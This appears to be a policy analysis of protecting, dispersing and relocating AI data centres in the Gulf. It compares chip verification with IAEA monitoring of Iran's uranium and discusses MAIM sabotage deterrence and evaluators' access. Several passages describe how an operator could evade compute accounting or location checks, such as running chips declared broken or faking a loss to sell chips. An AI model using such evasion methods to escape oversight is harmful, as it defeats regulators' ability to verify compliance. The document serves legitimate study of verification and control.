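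Distance within the UAE is a minor problem. A signal takes about 2 milliseconds to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre and back, a negligible delay in a 20-second step. However, the chips that share a single calculation exchange results many times within each step, so they have to stay in the same cluster. Zanon points out that each site therefore needs enough chips for a full copy of the model, along with its own power and cooling.

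A training run spread over several sites does have one big advantage in a war. If a strike stops one site, the others still hold the model and can continue more slowly, so the run doesn't depend on the last checkpoint being readable.

### More sites to guard

The table assumes that the UAE divides the planned 26 square kilometres equally among square sites, that every site holds the model's weights, and that each site has an independent 2% chance of a theft each year. The total length of fence grows with the square root of the number of sites, so nine sites need three times as much as one.

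| Sites | Capacity lost if one site is destroyed | Total fence | Fewest links needed to connect them | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 km | none | 2% |
| 4 | 25% | 41 km | 3 | 8% |
| 9 | 11% | 61 km | 8 | 17% |

Dispersing the campus across nine sites would limit the damage from an Iranian drone strike, because the other eight sites would keep working if one were hit. It would also make theft of the model more likely, because a thief could copy all the weights from any one site. The risks of theft at each site would not be independent, since the sites would share software and suppliers, and a flaw in that software could expose all nine at once.

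An operator could reduce the risk by keeping its best model at one or two well-guarded sites and running older models at the rest. The best model would then have less protection from strikes, because it would stop running if those sites were knocked out.

Dispersal also makes staffing harder. Staffing a guard post around the clock takes about five people, so nine sites with one gate each need 45 guards, compared with five for a single site with one gate. Guards are probably easier to find than engineers whom a developer trusts with its weights. If every site needs two such engineers on each shift to approve access, the operator has to trust many more people or let some of them approve remotely, which gives attackers another way in.

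Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November that security has to extend to substations, cable routes, subsea links and every vendor with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach to power, security* (2026). Nine sites have more of all of these than a single campus, except perhaps the subsea links.

Training across sites also conflicts with egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave a site. A link of 100 gigabits a second, which is useful for training according to the table on training, could carry a one-terabyte set of weights in 80 seconds. A cap low enough to prevent theft of the weights would also prevent the training. The operator could treat all the sites as one protected network and limit only what leaves it, but then an attacker who got into any site could reach the weights at full speed.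 The draft SL5 standard appears to rule out this arrangement because it confines weights to enclaves within a single building.

### Concrete, mountains and delay

Reuters' sources say the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect the project's cost or timetable. Brookings says such measures are available but costly, and may not work reliably against a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the surrounding power supply.

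Germany's costly underground plant at Kematen is a poor guide to the price of burying an AI data centre, because chips and electrical equipment make up much of an AI site's cost and cost the same underground. Removing the heat is more likely to be the expensive part. A 200-megawatt cluster inside a mountain still needs pipes to the surface and large cooling equipment in the open air, where a drone can hit it.

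This may be why the officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, rather than the whole campus. Storing data takes far less power and cooling than running a training cluster. Disused mines and Cold War bunkers already house data centres in the United States, China and Europe.

If hardening adds 10% to the cost of a $30 billion site, the owner spends an extra $3 billion. By a rough estimate, that pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the whole site by more than 10 percentage points. If a successful strike would destroy only a third of the site, hardening has to lower the chance of such a strike by more than 30 points. These thresholds ignore the output lost during repairs, which could justify spending considerably more.

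If burying 100,000 chips delays their use by six months, the owner also loses about 440 million chip-hours, about 50% more than it would lose by moving the same cluster into an existing building as quickly as xAI set up Colossus. The loss is smaller if the chips haven't been delivered, because the owner can postpone the order and perhaps buy newer ones. Chips already in the UAE could in principle be used elsewhere in the meantime, but their owner may need American permission to move them.

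### What an export licence ties down

US law gives the Commerce Department broad authority to allow or block exports of advanced chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for the chips. In October 2025, Stargate UAE's first buildings were going up while the American rules for exporting the best chips were still undefined, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

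The government treats individual licences as confidential, so outsiders generally cannot read the conditions on a particular shipment. A licence normally covers named parties and a stated use, and officials can add conditions about the site, security, reporting and inspections. A Validated End User authorisation approves specific sites in advance.

Whether a move needs new permission depends on where the chips are going and who will use them:

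- **To another country.** American rules call this a re-export. For advanced AI chips it generally needs a licence, unless an exception or an existing authorisation covers the new destination.
- **To another company in the UAE, or to a different use.** The rules call this an in-country transfer, which can also need a licence.
- **To another building with the same company and the same use.** This is not an in-country transfer under the general definition. But it may still breach a licence or authorisation that names the old site.

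The last kind of move is the one an operator would most want to make in a hurry, and whether it is allowed depends on a document that few people have seen. If OpenAI and Oracle run the first site and an Emirati company runs the second, the move also changes the user. Dispersing in peacetime gives the operator time to get every site and company approved, and the operator should probably seek approval for empty reserve halls at the same time.

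An attack does not by itself suspend a licensing requirement. An operator without a clause covering emergency moves would need a quick answer from the Commerce Department while the chips waited in a damaged building or on a lorry. Within nine days of the first drone strikes, Emirati banks got certificates to move data abroad. Approving a transfer of chips may be a harder decision for an official, because a government that regrets it can't easily get the chips back.

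Moving the work instead of the chips can also raise licensing questions. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) presents as an attempt to close a gap in the controls. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff), the rule means an overseas data centre can need a licence if it starts using covered chips already on its premises to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. If a strike stopped a Chinese company's usual data centre and its provider shifted a large workload to spare Nvidia chips in the UAE, the provider might need permission even though no hardware had moved.

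### Checking a chip's location by timing its reply

Location verification usually relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 150 kilometres.

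The test gives the chip's maximum distance from the server, because the reply cannot travel faster than light and any delay makes the chip seem further away than it is. To make the chip seem closer, an operator would have to extract its key and answer from a device near the server, or interfere with the server itself.

Suppose a server in Abu Dhabi sends a message to a chip and gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out China, more than 2,000 kilometres away, but does not prove that the chip is in the UAE. Even a reply in 3 milliseconds, which suggests a distance of up to 300 kilometres by fibre, leaves parts of Iran, Oman and Saudi Arabia possible. Servers in several cities can narrow the area, though cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. Half a millisecond of unexplained delay adds 50 kilometres to the estimated distance.

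This method could therefore probably show that chips had not gone to China, but not that they had stayed at Al Dhafra instead of moving to a reserve hall 20 kilometres away. War makes it less precise. If an attack cuts a cable and traffic takes a longer route, a chip that has never moved will seem further away. A chip without electricity cannot respond at all.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

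Nvidia sells a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia explained in May 2026 that a small program on each server sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service, which also checks the chips' attestations. The company had earlier presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional way to spot faults and save power.

On 30 November Nvidia made the service compulsory for *neoclouds* (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The service can give a chip's approximate location, according to Morales's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (2026). It estimates the location partly from the delay in communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

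Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold. Nvidia will also send people to check that chips are still at their authorised sites, and will use the software to confirm identities and locations during inspections by the Commerce Department's export office. It has not disclosed penalties for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The new requirement may not apply to Stargate UAE, because OpenAI and Oracle, which are due to run it, are American.

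Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval the act needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

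Inspections or company attestations could satisfy the act as drafted, as an alternative to a timed signal, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, but never put this in writing. Nvidia's announcement two and a half weeks later suggests he was right, at least about approximate locations.

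A version that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this is too slow. Rehman also objects that the text allows "periodic" audits, when inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice so that an operator can't move incriminating equipment first. Rehman has no legal background and the final text may differ, but the point about surprise is sound. Surprise inspections also create a difficulty for an operator under attack, which may have good reason to move its equipment suddenly.

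The committee's version calls for a way to verify whether chips have been illegally diverted to "destinations of concern". Timed signals might detect diversion to China, but they would not be enough to enforce a licence that names one building. The department would still need inspectors or reliable reports from the operator.

### When an evacuation looks like smuggling

Suppose drones cut the power to a licensed site. Fearing a second strike, the operator packs its racks over the next fortnight and sends them to a reserve hall in another emirate. Officials in Washington first see 100,000 chips stop responding, and then an inspector finds the approved building empty. A month later most of the chips respond again, with different delays, but some never do, which is much the same record a smuggler would leave after selling part of the cluster.

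Real damage makes the two cases even harder to tell apart. A dishonest operator could report that a fire had destroyed 28 racks and sell their 2,016 chips. That is more than half the number of chips in Yandex's three supercomputers combined, and the chips would be much faster. An operator that really lost 28 racks would have to produce the wreckage, with legible serial numbers, from a building that might still be under attack.

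The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard. Nvidia would have a strong reason to report early, because senators were questioning its chief executive about compliance with export controls on the day the act passed its last stage before the defence bill. If an operator had not explained its move before Nvidia reported, its next shipment could be put on hold while it was still connecting the previous one.

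The operator can make its account more credible by telling the Commerce Department before the lorries leave and sending a list of serial numbers. Once the chips restart in the new hall, Fleet Intelligence could help confirm quickly that they are genuine and nowhere near China. But it cannot check chips in crates, so this confirmation must wait until the restart, perhaps a month later.

A location service, however, makes it harder to keep a new site secret. An operator hiding from Iran wants as few people as possible to know the address, and the service adds Nvidia's staff and systems to those that might reveal it. A breach of the service could give an enemy a list of targets, though the locations would be approximate if it held only timing data. The risk would be lower if the service recorded only the country and only a few cleared officials held the street address.

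### Which work to put in the Gulf

Brookings argues that the useful question is which assets and workloads can go in which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. Its August paper sets out a research agenda but does not yet answer that question. It separates the risks more carefully than the usual debate about whether to build abroad at all. A host government can promise not to seize or interfere with the chips, but it can't guarantee that nobody will bomb them. A well-defended site may still make the United States dependent on its host, because leaving would be so expensive.

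Running finished models is the easiest AI work to justify locating in the Gulf, because users there get faster answers and other sites can take over if one fails. The weights still need protection, so a cautious developer might send only models whose loss it could tolerate.

The case for training frontier models in the UAE is weaker. Training gains little from being near users, and Brookings counts it, along with running models for research, among the activities with the most serious risks. If a safer country has enough electricity, the developer could train the model there and send the finished version to the UAE, which would avoid the choice between one exposed cluster and several sites to guard.

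Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are small enough to smuggle individually, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a much larger processor, is far harder to steal. A licensing state might therefore worry less about an emergency move of Cerebras machines, though their size and weight would also make them harder for their owner to evacuate.

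## When inspectors lose track: Iran's uranium and the oversight of AI compute

An official who licenses chips for one building in Abu Dhabi needs to know that the chips are still there. Nuclear inspectors have had to keep track of uranium in the same way for decades, and some proposals for checking AI development resemble their methods. Those methods stopped working in Iran in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has since been unable to say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is.

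### How inspectors keep track of uranium

Iran has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and a separate agreement with the IAEA sets out how the Agency can verify this. Iran must declare what nuclear material it holds and where, report any changes, and let inspectors in. The inspectors weigh and measure containers, seal the ones they have finished with, and leave cameras running. If the seals are intact on the next visit and the recordings have no gaps, the inspectors can rely on the old measurements. This unbroken record is called continuity of knowledge.

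Inspectors can keep track of nuclear material when it is moved. In October 2026 the IAEA was preparing to check the spent fuel at Iran's Bushehr power station before its transfer to a new store, probably in 2027, according to the Persian text of an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published. With that much notice, inspectors can measure the fuel in the old building, seal it for the journey and check the seals when it arrives.

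Countries must also send the IAEA the design of a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. The earlier rule set the deadline at about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped following the newer rule in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

Part of the record was already missing before the bombing. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran was making. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency will never be able to restore that part of the record. Inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they have no footage of production after the cameras were removed.

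### What is known about the stock, and what is suspected

Natural uranium is less than 1% U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb typically uses uranium enriched to about 90%. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the bombing began on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. It had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% stock, and the other 8 kg is an estimate. The IAEA treats 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the 60% stock could supply about ten bombs after further enrichment.

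Some of these checks were only days old. Inspectors had visited the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June.

On the day the bombing started, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a monitored site. Iran has not declared any such transfer.

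Nobody has publicly established that any of the uranium moved after that. Before the attack, Iran kept uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and satellite images later showed regular traffic around the entrance. The vehicles might have been carrying uranium, earth to block the tunnels, or equipment to repair them. The IAEA could not tell which, so in February 2026 it asked to inspect the tunnels.

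Most informed guesses are that the stock survived and stayed where it was. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the 60% uranium probably survived the June 2025 strikes. Grossi said in March 2026 that the Agency believed a large amount of it was in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), and in June 2026 he spoke of a "widespread impression" that it had not moved. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) raises the possibility that Iran has stored enriched uranium in another tunnel complex, dating from 2007.

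Inspectors need more than an impression, however. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi told reporters on 18 November 2026 that the Agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it.

### Seventeen months without a check

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Access then partly recovered. In September Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections after the attacks, and inspectors returned to several undamaged sites. Iran ended the agreement ten weeks later but continued to allow some visits. By late February 2026 inspectors had been to every undamaged site except a power station that was in early construction and held no nuclear material.

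The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the Agency stopped its inspections once more. By early June it had regained access only to Bushehr, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Because of the second war, the Agency lost access to undamaged sites that it had only just regained.

In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared nuclear material from peaceful use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Being unable to rule out diversion is different from having evidence of it. The agency aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of this kind of uranium within a month, but by the date of the report, seventeen months had passed since the bombing began.

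The IAEA also doesn't know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran announced the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Iran says the plant came under attack, and the IAEA wants to visit partly to check that. As a first step, the IAEA has offered to look at the design documents in Tehran.

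In a statement to IAEA members, Iran asked whether demands for immediate access to the bombed sites were just an attempt to gather intelligence for another attack, according to Lebanon24 (2026). Iran, Russia and China jointly said that full inspections depended on an end to attacks and threats, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevented access, and the IAEA insists that Iran cannot suspend its obligations.

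Iran's worry has some basis. The United States sits on the board that the IAEA reports to, and journalists had seen the confidential November report by the day it was dated. But a country that had diverted uranium would make the same argument. An AI company that hides its machines from drones, as Yandex did, would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out, and outsiders would find it just as hard to judge its motives.

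### Rebuilding the record

The IAEA first needs Iran to provide a special report on how much uranium it has and where it is, along with up-to-date designs of the damaged plants. Inspectors then have to enter bombed buildings and tunnels, which may be contaminated or unstable. They have to find the containers, weigh them, measure the enrichment and compare the results with the figures from June 2025. New seals and cameras are useful only after that, because if inspectors seal a container without measuring its contents, they still won't know what is in it.

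The comparison may not give a clear answer. Suppose inspectors find 435 kg of the 60% uranium. The missing 5.9 kg might have leaked from a damaged container or been taken, or it might never have existed, since the Agency had not verified the last 8 kg. Inspectors would need to study operating records and wreckage to tell which explanation is right, and some of both may be gone.

### Chips instead of uranium

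No comparable inspection system exists for AI, but researchers have worked out what one might look like. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, considers how governments might check compliance with a limit on large training runs. In the simplest method, which is close to the IAEA's, inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

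Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips through the supply chain rather than look for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a large building is becoming a less reliable sign of a large training run as developers get better at training across several sites. Moving a cluster immediately puts a register of approved buildings out of date, but a register of chips remains useful.

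Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Under "compute accounting", an operator records the work of each chip, and inspectors check a sample of that work by rerunning it in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

A move could leave a very large amount of computing unaccounted for. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If each chip in the 100,000-chip cluster considered earlier does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the cluster does 4 × 10¹⁹ and reaches the limit in about 70 hours. It could complete ten such runs in the 30 days that a move might take. Monthly checks, the IAEA's target for highly enriched uranium, would be far too infrequent.

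The cluster can't train anything while it is on lorries, so if inspectors can establish when the old hall lost power and when the new one got it, they only have to account for the hours when the chips had electricity. A cluster drawing around 200 megawatts gives off a lot of heat, which satellites may be able to detect at both sites.

They would have more trouble with a small part of the cluster. An operator could report 5,000 chips as delayed or broken and run them in a factory, where they would need only about 10 megawatts. At the same speed, these chips would reach the limit in about 58 days, so an inspector would want to see them well before then.

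### Which checks survive a move

| Check | In an undisturbed data centre | During and after a move |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifiers | Match the chips to a declared list | Still valid, but someone has to read the serial numbers or wait until the chips have power |
| Signed logs | Show what the chips did and reveal later changes | Old entries remain valid if a copy survives, but the journey leaves a gap |
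| Power and heat visible from outside | Show that a large cluster is running | Useful at both sites, if inspectors know where to look |
| On-site inspectors and cameras | Show whether chips leave | Stop at the old door, unless an inspector travels with the lorries |
| Seals on racks and cables | Show whether anyone has opened or rewired them | Engineers have to break them to pack the racks |
| Network taps | Show how much data enters and leaves | Stay behind, and inspectors have to install and test new ones |

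Inspectors could put new seals on the crates if they were present during packing, but they probably wouldn't be there during an attack. The IAEA stopped its inspections in Iran for safety reasons as soon as the bombing began, and an AI inspectorate would surely do the same.

One of the more promising checks that Scher and Thiergart discuss would be tedious to restore after a move. It divides a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones between groups. The chips can still run models for users, but the slow connections make large training runs inefficient. A 100,000-chip cluster would have about 780 groups, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a fast cable between any two of them.

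A security device attached to each chip would avoid much of this work. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could restrict which other chips a chip communicates with, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think a version for existing chips could be ready in under two years. The device would travel with the chip and could resume operating in the new hall, but its designers would have to ensure that jolts in transit did not trigger the tamper response.

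### Uranium stays in one place at a time

Uranium is much easier to hide than a large cluster. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is stored as uranium hexafluoride, which would weigh about 650 kg. As a solid it would take up roughly 130 litres, less than a bathtub, though it has to be kept in separate small containers to avoid a chain reaction. It needs no electricity and could sit in a tunnel for years. The 100,000-chip cluster weighs 1,900 tonnes and is useless without a power supply big enough for a city.

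On the other hand, uranium cannot be copied, so inspectors who find all 440.9 kg know that nobody else has it. Inspectors who find an AI model's weights where the developer said they were have learned almost nothing about whether another copy exists. A trillion-parameter model also fits in the memory of a single modern rack, so someone with a stolen copy could run it for a small number of users in an ordinary building.

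The uranium itself also shows some of what has been done to it. If Iran had enriched part of its 60% stock further, it would have less uranium at 60%, some above that level and some below it, and inspectors could check whether the amounts added up. A chip used for a month in a forbidden training run looks the same as one stored in a crate for that month, so inspectors would have to rely on logs, electricity records and people.

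For these reasons, a large cluster should be easier to find again than Iran's uranium, but inspectors may be unable to establish how many copies of its model exist. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitoring it closely, so that inspectors know about every running copy. An emergency transfer of the weights would undermine this arrangement, even if the developer was honest and the copy arrived safely. Interviews and whistleblower protection, which Scher and Thiergart also recommend, might then be the best remaining way to learn about extra copies, because the staff who made them would know.

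### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments may not wait for inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens them. A state far ahead in AI could dominate its rivals or lose control of its own system, they reason, and either would endanger the rivals' survival. A rival would therefore act before the project succeeded. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. They expect major powers, knowing this, to avoid an all-out bid for dominance.

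Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. It works only if data centres stay easy to disable. They say that building deep underground to escape it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and that rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. They also want data centres built in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and they want inspections to help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

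Under MAIM, how rivals respond to a move depends heavily on the destination. If a developer moves a cluster from the edge of a city to a known site in the desert, its rivals can still disable it, and an attack would do less harm to bystanders. If it moves the cluster into a mountain or to a secret address, they may lose the ability to stop the project later, which gives them a reason to attack sooner. They might be most tempted to attack while the racks are on the road. The owner may only be trying to escape a third country's drones, but the move would look the same to its rivals.

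Nuclear strategists often reached the opposite conclusion about hiding weapons, regarding missile submarines as stabilising because an enemy that can't destroy them gains little by striking first. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that MAIM threatens a preventive attack on a project that has not yet harmed anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack.

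Whether protecting a cluster calms a crisis therefore depends on why the enemy wants to hit it. Iran had economic and military reasons to attack data centres in the Gulf, and if one became too hard to damage, Iran could attack something else. A state that fears the model itself has no substitute target, so planned improvements in protection give it a reason to attack before they are finished.

Other critics doubt that states could detect a dangerous project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that watching chips and data centres would miss advances in algorithms, which might let a developer achieve much more with the same hardware. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for clearer and earlier limits, because a state that waits until AI is rapidly improving itself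 may have too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence does not need perfect monitoring or precise limits, since a state that only suspects its rivals would act still has reason to be careful.

That reply is reasonable in calm conditions, but it would be much harder to defend after a sudden move. Rivals would lose much of what they knew about the project just when the state running it seemed to be trying to evade them. Imperfect information may be enough to make a state cautious about starting a dangerous project, but it also makes rivals more likely to attack a harmless one by mistake.

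Iran's case also gives reason to doubt that sabotage would solve the problem. Before June 2025, inspectors were visiting Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but the most dangerous uranium probably survived, and the inspections that had kept track of it ended. By November 2026, the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, whereas the IAEA's monitoring under the 2015 deal and related rules had cost about €10.4 million a year. An attack on an AI developer could similarly destroy its chips while a copy of the weights survived elsewhere, held by people with strong reasons to hide it.

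Telling a rival about a move beforehand might reduce the danger, but a rival that is already bombing data centres could use the information to attack the new site. The owner could instead give the new address to a neutral inspectorate, which would confirm only that the cluster had arrived and was not training. The owner would have to trust the inspectorate to keep the location secret, and Iran says it does not trust the IAEA to do that.

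### Evaluators and regulators at home

Most of the people who oversee AI companies today are domestic regulators and invited evaluators, and a move affects them differently. Some AI developers promised in 2026 to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An evaluator who works through an account on the developer's network doesn't need to be near the chips, so a move might not affect them. But if the developer rebuilds its access list in a hurry, it may leave evaluators off because they aren't needed to restart the model. If the new site belongs to another company or is in another country, the host may also have to agree to let them in, which the developer cannot promise.

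Evaluators who keep their access should test the system again after it restarts. Even if the weights are identical, the filters and monitoring software around them may be missing or set up differently, so an evaluation from before the move may no longer describe the system users now have.

Regulators would mostly keep their legal powers over the company, but they might not hear about a move in time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Moving a model does not count as an incident by itself, and even the theft of its weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer could lose drives holding the weights on the way to a new data centre without having to report it under that part of the law.

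An embedded evaluator could fill that gap by watching the copying and packing and keeping an independent list of what left the building. This would help only if the evaluator's agreement allowed it to tell a regulator what it had seen.

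## What a relocation plan would have to settle

An evaluator who watches the packing can only record what leaves, so somebody else has to decide what should leave, in what order and on whose authority. It helps to make these decisions before an attack. In 2001 the crew of an American spy plane had less than an hour to make similar ones, with almost no practice.

### Fifty-five minutes on the EP-3

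On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3, an aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, over the South China Sea. The pilot regained control after the EP-3 fell more than 14,000 feet, and he landed on the Chinese island of Hainan 29 minutes after the collision. About 26 minutes later, the crew of 24 handed the aircraft over to Chinese soldiers. The fullest account is *EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2001), a top-secret review by the EP-3 Cryptologic Assessment Team for the Navy and the National Security Agency. The Intercept made the leaked review public in *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017).

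The crew had a plan for destroying secret material. The squadron's instructions gave individual crew members a checklist, and a copy was on board, but nobody consulted it. Only one of the 24 had taken part in a destruction drill in flight. Fifteen had learned about the procedures without practising them, and eight had no training in them.

The aircraft carried no shredders, so the crew attacked laptops with the fire axe, a dull hatchet about 16 inches long. On the installed equipment, they mostly battered the screens and controls, which were easy to reach, and the tougher signal processors survived. Someone used the aluminium box of encryption keys as a hammer until it burst open, and the crew lost time picking up the contents. People in the cockpit passed papers back for destruction so hastily that the pilots lost their emergency checklists. The crew also disabled their secure radios early,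 which cut them off until after the landing.

The worst losses came from a misunderstanding. The officer responsible for communications intelligence thought the plane would come down in the sea, so the operators packed their secret papers into a cabinet and put an undamaged laptop containing signals-analysis software in the galley. The officer who was supposed to oversee the destruction knew the plane would land, but he was busy using the axe and throwing things out of a hatch, and didn't tell the others. The mission commander assumed the destruction was finished and left the plane without ordering a search.

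The *EP-3 Damage Assessment* concludes that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive, and that poor training was the main reason they didn't. A separate Navy investigation found no fault with the crew, who had worked "with very little time prior to landing" and were probably in shock, according to CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*. Both judgements can be right, because twenty-nine minutes could be plenty for a crew that has practised but far too little for one that has to invent a procedure in a damaged aircraft. Both investigations recommended drills.

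The loss of the encryption equipment did little harm. Its designers had assumed that an enemy would capture some of it, so its secrecy depended on keys that normally changed daily. Within 15 hours of the landing, the United States had replaced every key except one for the GPS satellites. But planners had assumed that the crew would destroy the signals-intelligence equipment in time. The reviewers rated the damage to tactical intelligence-gathering against China as medium, meaning that recovery would take a concerted effort.

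An AI developer should therefore assume that it will lose some disks, and make sure that any it loses are unreadable. Unlike the Navy, which could make captured keys useless by issuing new ones, a developer cannot do anything about readable weights once somebody else has them.

The crew also came from two organisations that trained in different countries, and the full team often didn't meet until its first mission. A large AI site can have the same problem, because the developer, the cloud company and the landlord may all employ people there, and those people need to practise together. The reviewers wanted timed drills with a simultaneous second emergency. At a data centre, that might be a power cut or a manager who doesn't answer the phone.

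### Destroying the key instead of the disks

A data centre has thousands of drives, and overwriting them, the ordinary way to wipe them, is slow. A 20-terabyte hard drive takes about 28 hours at 200 megabytes a second. Physically damaging the drives is quicker but less reliable. In a July 2025 draft of its guidance, NIST, the American standards institute, warns that cutting a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read.

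If the data is already encrypted, staff can destroy the key instead, a method the draft calls cryptographic erase. The scrambled data stays on the disk, but nobody can read it. Destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the disk is.

Erasing a disk by destroying its encryption key works only if the data was encrypted before it first reached the disk and staff can find and destroy every copy of the key. NIST advises against relying on this method where someone turned on encryption later, because older readable data may remain. Anyone who obtains a backup key held elsewhere can read the disk again. According to NIST (2025), the final text of Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

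A copy of the weights kept abroad needs a key outside the threatened site. If the local disks use the same key, staff can't permanently lock them by destroying it without also losing the copy abroad. The developer should use two keys, one that exists only at the site, where staff can destroy it, and another for the remote copy, held by that copy's key holders. Staff also have to cut the power to the racks, because a running model's weights are in the chips' memory in usable form.

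If a verified copy of the weights exists elsewhere, destroying the local encryption key is nearly always safer than moving the disks by lorry. If the alarm proves false, the owner only has to copy the weights back. If the disks hold the only copy, the choice depends on the threat. A drone strike does not let the attacker read the disks, and many disks survive a fire in another part of the building, so destroying the only key would guarantee a loss that the attack might not cause. Destroying the key makes sense when soldiers are likely to take the building and the owner would rather have no model than let them run it.

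None of this disables the chips, which a captor could use for its own models. Destroying them takes much longer. Twenty people each breaking one chip a minute would need almost 17 hours to destroy 20,000.

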